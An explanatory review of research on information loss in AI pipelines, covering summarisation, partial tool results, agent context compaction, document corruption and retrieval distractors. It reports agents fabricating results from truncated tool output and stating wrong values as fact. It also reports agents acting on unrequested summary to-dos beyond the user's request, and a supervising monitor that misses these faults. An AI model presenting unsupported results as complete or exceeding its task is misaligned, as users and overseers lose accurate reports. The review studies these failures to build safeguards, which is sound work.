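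The notes left out the risk because the model copied revenue, expenses and cash from the beginning of the text until it ran out of space, often in the middle of a sentence. More space might have kept the risk in the notes for the short filings. The decision stage could not take the risk into account because it reasoned from these notes, which were accurate but omitted the one point that should have changed its decision.

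### When a shorter text gives a better answer

Giving the model the whole source can cause a similar loss if the source is long. When Liu and Liu added unrelated text until the filing reached 128,000 tokens, the influence of the risk fell from 3.2 points to 0.4, no more than that of neutral text. The model still gave the facts for all twelve companies when asked about the risk directly.

Stronger models did better. The influence fell by about half in a more capable commercial system, but the largest open-weight model still showed an effect of 3.4 points at full length. In a related result, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small, older models from Meta and Mistral could fail at long versions of tasks they solved in short form, even when they retrieved all the evidence accurately.

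A short restatement can therefore help if it covers the risk that bears on the question. Liu and Liu asked the model what was in the filing about the specific risk, then put its answer directly before the investment question and kept the full filing in the context window. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the influence of the risk to 8.5 points, while a word-for-word copy of the original paragraph in the same place raised it to only 1.3 points. On twelve complete real filings with real disclosures, the restatement had an effect of 4.3 points, while the disclosure had no effect when the model read the filing directly.

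In the short filings, the restatement raised the effect of the risk from 3.2 to 12.6 points, but the experiment does not show which weight is right. The restatement may replace neglect with overreaction. The researchers also knew which risk to ask about because they had chosen it, whereas a pipeline reading an unfamiliar filing would need some way to identify what to ask about. The study covers only twelve companies and is a preliminary draft, so the exact effect sizes may change.

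*Thinking as Compression* (2026) supports the more general point that a shorter context can be better. It optimises a reasoning model's written thoughts to serve as a compressed context for answering a question. On four sets of questions about long documents, these notes often led to better answers than the full text when they were a quarter or an eighth of its length, probably because they left out distracting material.

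Compression thus seems safest when the summariser is given the question and later stages can still access the source. A generic summary that replaces the source is the riskiest arrangement and also the easiest to build.

These results make the financial experiment described earlier harder to interpret. It treated the decision from the full document as the standard, but a model reading a long filing may also neglect a risk in the middle, so some of the changes after compression could be improvements. The experiment shows that summaries often change decisions, but it is weaker evidence of how often they make decisions worse.

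### When a tool returns only part of the data

A tool that returns the first 500 rows of a table, or one of twenty pages of search results, leaves out data before the model sees it. This has the same effect as a careless summary, except that the tool usually cuts by position, regardless of what the missing part contains.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compares this fault with eight others. The researchers built a test system with real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks, each of which needs two to seven tool calls and has another route to the right answer if the usual one fails. Two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through the tasks in a total of 2,100 runs while the test system introduced faults.

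The researchers compared each final answer with the known result. They counted an answer as fabricated if it gave a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
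| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program ends with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Partial results led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as any other fault. In one run, the tool returned half the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

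The answer follows from the agent's input, although the paper counts this as a fabrication. The agent added the rows correctly, and nothing it received indicated that others were missing.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger because it includes runs in which this fault changed nothing, for instance because the tool had only one row to return. This was true of 84 of the 307 runs in which the fault occurred.

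To test whether the content of the tool's response caused the fabricated answers, the researchers changed only that content and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. A misleading partial result led to fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. This is the best evidence in the study, because it rules out the possibility that partial results led to more fabrication only because they occurred in harder tasks.

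The researchers call this unnoticed acceptance of faulty data silent ingestion. They base this on the finding that agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that noticed the problem could have gone straight to another source instead of repeating the call, as the task design allowed. Still, many agents clearly noticed nothing, since more than a third of the runs with partial results ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

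*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures more directly whether agents notice a bad tool result. It tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Some tool calls returned an explicit error. Others succeeded but returned altered content, with a number off by 20 to 60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with altered content.

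Even 58.8% overstates how often agents detected the altered content, because they would have reported a problem in some of those trials anyway. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had introduced no fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own.

Instructions to be careful helped little. In Kraishan's test, which covered only one pair of models, instructing agents to check each tool result did not change how often they detected a fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but after partial results it went from 38% to 40%. When an agent treats partial rows as the full set, nothing indicates to it that the instruction applies.

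The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that fabrication after partial results rose from 38 to 52% when agents could not write out their reasoning before each action. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The two comparisons differ because the first removes written reasoning altogether, while the second adds a longer phase of it to models that can already comment as they work. Some written reasoning between steps seems to help, but these results are not good evidence that more of it helps further.

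### What a monitor caught and cost

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also tests a monitor, a second language model that watches the agent. The monitor is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the agents it supervises. Once an error has appeared in the trace, the monitor reviews each later step and can tell the agent to change course, up to five times per run.

Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

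1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For a sum, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the tools returned.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked.

The agent may revise its answer once after an objection. The researchers used code for most of the checking because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, performed badly. That version raised 118 objections, 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

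The finished monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 agent steps. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model advising weaker ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already among the better agents, fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

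The monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it starts supervising only after a visible error, and a shortened result does not produce one. The final checks cannot catch the fault either. In the revenue case, code that adds up the returned rows also gets $32,000 and confirms the wrong total.

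Without its fourth check, the monitor was no better than having none on partial results, where the fabrication rate was 40.7%. In the revenue case, separately counting the rows in the database would have exposed the error immediately.

### Recording what is missing

An incomplete result can look complete, so one remedy is to make every stage report what it left out. For example, a tool could report that it returned 500 of 1,000 rows. The comparison between partial results and explicit refusals suggests that agents would often respond sensibly to such a notice, but the researchers did not test partial results with a warning.

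Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the log of an industrial shift into a structured report for the next crew. The first version gave a language model the whole log and asked for the whole report. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format that other programs can read, but none had content in every required section. A crew that found no pending tasks in the report could not tell whether there were none or the model had dropped them.

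In the new version, ordinary code copies everything that has a single correct value in the log, such as times, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. The model only classifies entries and interprets free text. This raised the share of complete reports from 0 to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which operators had logged no system conditions, so the team made the program add an entry recording what it had examined and that it had found nothing. After that, all the reports were complete.

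The test used 15 synthetic logs, and its completeness measure checks whether a section has content, not whether the content is right. This matters most for the new entries, because if the model overlooks a follow-up task in the handover note, the program records that it reviewed the note and identified no tasks. The next crew then reads a definite statement where it would previously have found a suspicious gap.

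## What an agent loses when it compresses its own record

Compaction replaces most of an agent's working record with a summary, so the agent often has no original to check. By contrast, when a pipeline shortens a filing or a set of warranty terms, the original usually still exists, and a later stage could in principle go back to it.

### One round of compaction

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the usual procedure. When the record exceeds a set size, the context window contains four things: the fixed instructions, including the user's task (P), the previous summary (Mₜ₋₁), everything that has happened since that summary (Hₜ), and the latest action with its result (Rₜ). A separate call to a language model, the compressor, turns them into a new summary:

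Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The surrounding program then removes the old summary and the history. The agent receives only P, Mₜ and Rₜ. The compressor uses Mₜ when it writes the next summary, so a mistake in one summary can carry over into later ones.

The compressor's instructions usually require more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them require the summary to include decisions or next steps. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, requires five lists: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, the user's pending requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates.

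Identifiers in a summary normally come from the environment (the apps, files and websites the agent works with), while to-dos are often the compressor's own inferences about what should happen next. Before compaction, the agent can tell the two apart because the record stores tool results and the agent's reasoning as separate items. Afterwards, both are bullet points in the same summary with no source given, and the tool results the agent could have checked them against are gone.

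In one of Min and Chen's tasks, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compressor wrote a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for. Compaction leaves the user's request unchanged, so the original wording was still in the context window, but the agent followed the to-do.

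### Failures that follow a summary entry

Min and Chen studied this problem on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, attempted each task three times and summarized its own record, producing 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. An entry counted as supported if a tool result or the previous summary established it. The unsupported share was 3.4% for identifiers, 21.0% for decisions, 67.7% for to-dos and 86.1% for pending requests.

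Min and Chen treat the last two percentages as upper limits because the separate model that labelled the entries tended to mark supported ones as unsupported. The user's task also doesn't count as a source, because the agent can still read it after compaction. OpenClaw automatically copies the task to the top of the pending requests, and these copies could make up nearly half of the 1,384 pending-request entries.

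Most unsupported entries are also harmless. In a sample of about 300 decisions and to-dos, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones.

The agent failed in 44 of the 270 runs. Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the task's reference solution was faulty, and traced each of the other 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. Tool results supported four of those entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

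In 15 runs the entry restated the task with a different meaning, as in the movie example. In five it added something nobody had asked for. One task was only to refund a payment, but the compressor added a to-do to verify and report the resulting transaction. The agent finished by submitting 8217 as its answer, although the task didn't call for one.

Agents probably carry out summary entries in most successful runs too, since the summary is nearly all they have. Min and Chen traced only the failures, so the 29 cases don't show how much an unsupported entry raises the risk. The 35 runs come from only ten task templates, one of which accounts for nine failures. Counting each pattern once per template leaves 19 cases, 15 of which followed an entry. Language models did the tracing, but two independent rounds agreed on which failures followed an entry.

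In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log gave a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the compressor recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed in two of three runs with this entry in the summary, and succeeded in all three when a filter removed it.

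### Deleting entries that have no source

The filter is Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction. It checks each new summary before the agent sees it:

1. Code splits the summary into its bullet points.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages in the tool results. The passages for all entries go into a shared pool of evidence.
3. A judge model receives the entries, this evidence, the previous summary and the task. It estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary, as opposed to only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task.
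4. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as the compressor wrote them.

The compressor adds new unsupported entries at every compaction. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary survived into the next, yet each summary contained about four of them.

Min and Chen tested the method on 168 other AppWorld tasks and on 95 OfficeBench tasks, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts.

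| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary compaction | With source judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

In the first three rows, the filter recovered roughly 40 to 70% of the loss from compaction. In the fourth, the agent already did slightly better with summaries than with its full history. The filter had a smaller effect on average accuracy, ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 5.3.

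The judge usually needed one request per compaction and cost between $1.19 and $1.52 per 1,000 tasks. Shorter summaries also reduced the tokens used by the agent and the compressor by 1.3 to 8.0%. Min and Chen used Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, as the judge. When the compressor's own model was the judge, results were worse than with ordinary compaction in three of the four settings.

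The judge checks where an entry came from, not whether it is true or complete. In the coolant pump example, an entry about the 24-month warranty would pass because a tool result contained it.

The filter can also delete useful information. In one task, the compressor had noted that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. After the filter removed the note, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. This risk is probably higher in a long conversation, where the user adds conditions along the way, than in these tests, where each task was a single instruction that stayed visible to the model.

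### What the compressor leaves out

Deleting entries cannot restore information that the compressor omitted. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how well an agent can continue without that information. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 workspace tasks from an internal collection. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve models then each compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent resumed from the same point with each summary and could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

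On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%. Some of the failures may have little to do with compaction, because the action limit is tight and even an agent with the full history might take a longer route the second time.

More than nine in ten failed runs ended because the agent ran out of actions, which makes the failure visible. In the rest, the agent typically stopped with a wrong answer while it still had actions left.

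GPT-5.6 Sol compared the summaries with the full histories and labelled six kinds of error. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand. The table shows how often each kind occurred in the failed runs.

| Error | What the compressor did | Early failures (%) | Ran out of actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | Left out an important fact, piece of evidence or identifier | 47.8 | 48.8 |
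| Factual distortion | Made a claim that the history contradicts | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Premature commitment | Presented an open hypothesis as settled | 56.7 | 46.0 |
| Lost resolution | Dropped or reopened a question that the agent had settled | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Progress or state loss | Misreported which work was finished or still to do | 55.2 | 44.6 |
| Constraint or goal distortion | Changed or lost a target, restriction or criterion | 25.4 | 24.3 |
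| At least one of the six | | 92.5 | 85.8 |

These percentages don't show that the errors caused the failures, because they cover only failed runs, and successful runs may contain many of the same errors. But the agent's behaviour is consistent with the labelled errors. In failed runs with a critical omission, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than in failed runs without one. In failed runs with a distorted constraint or goal, it was 10.5 points more likely to treat an unconfirmed assumption as fact.

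One of the searches illustrates premature commitment. The question concerned a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had formed from two such schools in 1991. In the original run, it kept searching and found the correct match, Veritas College in South Africa, after another 31 actions. But one compressor listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the name of that college's girls' school after one more check.

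Several other compressors noted that Emmanuel is a Hebrew name. Most of the runs that then abandoned Emmanuel settled on a college formed from three schools, which didn't fit either. Summaries from 10 of the 12 models led mainly to early failures.

All 12 summaries also called the town a gold-rush town, although the question specified only that its history went back to the second half of the 19th century. This time the inference came from the agent, which had added the gold rush to its search phrases as a guess. The compressors passed it on as part of the task, so the summaries again did not distinguish fact from inference.

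Agents try to recover the information they have lost. Chen and colleagues found that the agent tried to reconstruct earlier facts or progress in 95.1% of failed runs where the label applied. This often used up the remaining actions, and in 54.8% of failed runs the agent repeated work it had already completed. Recovery also depends on the agent noticing that something is missing. When a compressor records a guess as fact, as with Emmanuel College, the agent has little reason to look further.

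How much an agent loses when it compresses its record depends on where its progress is stored. In web searches, success fell from 52.9% when the agent compressed its record a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it did so at three quarters. In software repairs, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, because the agent's changes to the code remained in the files. At the three-quarter point, an agent with neither history nor summary still completed 71.9% of the repairs, but only 7.4% of the searches. This suggests that agents would lose less if they saved their findings to files as they worked.

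Compaction can also help by removing dead ends. One search had run for 145 rounds without producing a candidate. For 11 of the 12 models, most runs that continued from the model's summary succeeded, and the successful runs needed a median of 14 more actions, compared with 49 in the original. GPT-5.6 Sol found the decisive article in old search results; the agent had never opened it.

### When the record is a document

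Files survive compaction, but they are useful only if the agent keeps them intact. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tests this with DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 editing environments from 52 fields such as accounting and music notation. Each environment has a real document and pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into chronological order. A model that made no errors would return the original ledger.

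The second edit is meant to undo the first. Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model receives the files and the instruction but no summary of earlier work, so an error can spread only through the document. A program written for the document's field then scores how similar the result is to the original. For example, a recipe's ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and its tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

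Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives similarity scores for six of them. A score of 100 means the document is intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
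| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was 50. A short test would have missed much of this. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits but almost 16 points apart after 20.

The losses slow down over time but don't stop. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of its remaining score in every round trip, it would have ended at about 56 instead of 71.5. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models, all four continued to decline, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60.

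These averages don't show how suddenly the damage occurs. About 80% of the total loss came from drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55.2% of its runs, and many of its other round trips left the document almost intact. A user who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong could therefore trust the model too soon. Stronger models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, which is probably harder to notice.

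The session that first damages a document makes an ordinary mistake, which someone could catch by comparing the session's output with its input. Later sessions don't have access to the original, so they can handle their input correctly and still pass the mistake on.

Scores fell further on larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. The tool setup was basic, so a better-designed editing agent might do well where this one did not.

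The round trips measure whether content survives repeated editing, not whether each edit is good, so a model can do the first edit poorly and still score well if the result is easy to reverse. In a check of about 12,400 edits, the models attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of cases, so some scores may be too generous. A low score doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong. Because the scale is weighted, a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the text is wrong.

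People rarely reorganise a whole document and then restore it ten times in a row. Much ordinary editing is more local, and models found local changes easier than splitting or merging files in this test. A user may also notice a mistake and correct it before the next edit. But real documents are often longer than the 2,000 to 5,000 tokens used here, and real instructions are often less precise. The scores are therefore not a direct estimate of the damage a model does in everyday office work.

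Results also varied widely by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The newest models in the study date from early 2026. Current models probably do less damage, since the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

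## Documents that resemble the question but do not answer it

Retrieval can fail by filling the context window with distractors, which are documents that resemble the question but do not contain the answer. A distractor causes a wrong answer only if the retriever selects it and the model then relies on it. Better search can keep distractors out of the context window, but it does not help the model ignore those that get in.

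### Why the wrong document can rank first

A retriever that uses embeddings represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks passages by their cosine similarity to the query, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length ‖q‖ or ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of that list's squared entries.

Suppose the clerk asks how long the warranty on the P200 coolant pump lasts. In this toy embedding, four numbers measure how much a text is about pumps, warranties, the P200 and maintenance.

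| Text | Pumps | Warranties | P200 | Maintenance | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's query | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Warranty terms for the older P100 pump | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| P200 service manual, with one sentence on its 12-month warranty | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |

For the P100 terms, the calculation is (9 + 9 + 0 + 0) / (√19 × √18) = 18 / 18.5 = 0.97. These terms rank far ahead of the manual, although only the manual answers the question. The model number determines which document is right but contributes little to the score. Much of the manual concerns maintenance, which lowers its score further.

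Real embeddings have hundreds of entries without such clear meanings, so it is harder to predict how a single detail will affect them. But the terms for two pumps from one supplier share most of their wording, as do two editions of the same annual report, so each pair is likely to get similar embeddings.

Keyword search would probably do better here. BM25, a standard method, gives more weight to words that few documents contain, so "P200" would strongly affect the ranking. Shared words are still weak evidence that a page contains the answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured this with 2,250 questions that annotators wrote about 800 PDF documents. A search for pages that shared single words with the question typically returned about 4,000 pages, of which only 0.03% contained the evidence. A search for three consecutive shared words returned about one page, but it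 found only 51% of the evidence.

Whether the model can detect a bad match depends on how the system stores its documents. Most systems cut them into short passages. If a passage reads "The warranty on the P100 lasts 24 months", the model can detect that it concerns another pump. If the name P100 appears only in the document's title and the passage reads "The warranty lasts 24 months from purchase", the model cannot detect the mismatch. Its answer of 24 months then follows from the passage but is wrong for the pump in question. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reduced this problem in their tests by attaching the article's title and section names to every passage.

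Even when the passage names the P100, each step in the trace can be correct on its own. The model may write that the P100's warranty lasts 24 months, which is true, and submit "24 months". This is path deviation, because the trace is about the wrong pump.

### Measuring how strongly a passage distracts

Researchers used to sort irrelevant passages into two groups, random passages and passages on the right topic that lack the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that only the second group made answers worse. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of how distracting a passage is.

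They give a model one question (q) and one passage (p) that does not contain the answer. The instructions are to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not decline:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score is the probability that the model answers anyway instead of identifying the passage as useless. The researchers obtain this probability from the model without having it write out a response. To ensure that passages are irrelevant, they exclude any that contain the reference answer or that a separate model classifies as implying it.

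One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right answer is "Honeysuckle Rose". A passage written for the test by Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in "Smokey and the Bandit II". The passage's distracting effect was between 0.97 and 1.00 for three models with about 3 billion parameters. One of them, Falcon-3-3B, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even though this passage explicitly called the claim false and the model also had a passage with the right film.

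The same passage scored only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues found that different models rank passages in much the same order, and they conclude that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage. That may be true of the order, but in this example the strength of the effect differed greatly between models.

The score can also rise when the passage has no influence, because a model that already knows the answer may ignore the instruction and answer from memory. The researchers point out that this affects all passages for a question about equally, so comparisons within a question remain valid. But they also apply the same cutoffs to every question, calling a distractor hard above 0.8 and weak below 0.2, so some of their hard distractors may be harmless passages paired with questions the model could already answer.

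To find out what makes a passage distracting, they had Claude write four kinds:

- a passage on a closely related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own
- a passage that gives a different answer for a hypothetical situation
- a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it
- a passage that offers a wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have been"

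The hedged wrong answers distracted models most on average, and the passages on related topics least. Ordinary search results were also among the most distracting passages. The researchers built a retriever to find distractors by subtracting the embedding of the answer from that of the question, but the passages it found were less distracting than those from an ordinary search.

### What a hard distractor costs

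Amiraz and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy, using general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, a public benchmark. The model always received the passage with the right answer, either alone or with one distractor. They tested both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The last column compares hard with weak distractors.

| Model | Right passage only (%) | With weak distractor (%) | With hard distractor (%) | Hard versus weak (points) |
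|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | −7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | −4.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | −7.0 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | −8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | −6.7 |

The often-quoted loss of 6 to 11 points comes from comparing the right passage plus a hard distractor with the right passage alone. The loss from a hard distractor is about 5 to 8 points when compared with a weak one. This is the better measure of distraction because the model reads two passages in both cases. The right passage was always present, so these errors come entirely from how the models used the passages they were given.

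The researchers also tried to remove the weakness by training two small Llama models to answer 800 questions correctly, with five passages per question. In the ordinary versions of the training set, the passages were the top search results. In the hard version, half of the questions had one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half had five strong distractors.

For the 3B model, the hard version gave accuracy 2.1 to 7.6 points higher than the better of the ordinary ones, depending on the test set. For the 8B model, the result ranged from 0.8 points lower to 2.6 points higher.

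Most of the improvement came from questions for which none of the five passages contained the answer. On the TriviaQA benchmark, the 3B model answered 54.1% of these questions correctly after hard training, compared with 36.9% after training on ordinary search results. On questions with a relevant passage, the figures were 82.3% and 79.4%.

A model can answer the first kind of question only from memory, so the training seems to have taught the models to ignore useless passages and rely on memory. This habit is good for trivia but bad for questions about a company's warranty terms, which the model has never seen. It should usually decline to answer those questions when the passages are useless.

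### Why better search can bring stronger distractors

The experiments above put a distractor in the context window on purpose. To see how often retrieval puts one there in practice, Cuconasu and colleagues searched Wikipedia for answers to questions from three public benchmarks. They used BM25 and an embedding model called BGE, each with and without a reranker. A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each of the first results (here, the first 25) and reorders them. This is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings but allows a closer comparison.

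The table shows how often the top results included a hard distractor, and how often Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly from the top five.

| Search method | Hard distractor in top 5 (%) | Hard distractor in top 10 (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

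Each better search method led to more hard distractors, which are passages that resemble an answer but don't contain one, but also to more correct answers. A good retriever makes fewer mistakes than a poor one, but the wrong passages it returns look much more like answers. Those from a poor retriever are often plainly off topic, so the model can easily ignore them. Amiraz and colleagues explain that passages the retriever wrongly ranks as relevant can mislead the model for the same reason.

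The reranker is a good example of this because it cannot add passages. After BM25, it raised the share of questions with a hard distractor in the top five from 37.1% to 49.3% by moving such passages up from lower ranks. It also moved up passages containing the answer, and accuracy rose by 8 points. After BGE, whose ranking was already good, accuracy rose by only half a point. The gain was about two points when the researchers reversed the order of the passages, putting the top result closest to the question.

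A reranker is most useful when the first search finds the right document but ranks it too low. It cannot recover a document that the search missed. If a user asks about the P200's warranty and the collection contains warranty terms only for the P100, a reranker will probably put the P100 terms first. A filter that admits only P200 documents would exclude them, if someone has labelled the documents by product.

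Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that, for more than 60% of their questions, retrieval brings up passages that make answers less accurate. But their count shows only that the top ten results usually include a passage that a small model would probably answer from if it saw nothing else. It doesn't show whether that passage changes the answer when the model also sees better ones.

In another of their tests, they placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors, then replaced one of the four with a hard distractor. Accuracy fell by about 6 points. If roughly half of all searches put a hard distractor in the top five, this suggests an average loss of about 3 points when the right passage is also present. This estimate is rough because some searches return several hard distractors and others miss the right passage altogether.

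The tested models tended to give more weight to passages at the beginning and end of the list, but placing the top results there did no better than a random order in almost all configurations. Hard distractors also rank near the top, so they gain just as much from those positions.

### How well models cope with imperfect search

Retrieval generally helps despite these problems. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work exaggerated the danger by using artificially constructed documents. They instead gave 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 the passages that a search returned for 1,500 questions, varying the number of passages from 5 to 100 and presenting them in three different orders.

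Their main measure compares answers with and without retrieval. Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly with k passages in order o, and 0 if it does not. Let f(q, 0) be the result without any passages. The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations in which

f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Two further measures show how often adding passages leaves the answer at least as good as before and how little the result depends on the order of the passages. All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

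The no-degradation rate can make retrieval look less harmful than it is. A model that gets a question wrong from memory cannot do worse with retrieval, so every such question counts as a success. If a model knows the answer to half of the questions and has a no-degradation rate of 90%, retrieval has spoiled one in five of the answers that the model would otherwise have got right.

This also helps explain why larger models sometimes had lower rates than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues note that a model that knows more has more correct answers to lose. They tried giving models their own draft answer from memory along with the search results, which made the models more robust but limited how much they could gain from retrieval.

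More recent models differ widely in how they handle distractors. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them on research-level questions that doctoral students had derived from theoretical papers. Each question comes with a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average. Some explain the concepts needed for the answer, while others cover the same topic but not those concepts. The researchers tested four conditions: no documents, the relevant documents, all documents, and only a list of the necessary concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models and the average for all 14.

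| Model | No documents | Relevant documents | Relevant documents and distractors | List of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 83.8 |
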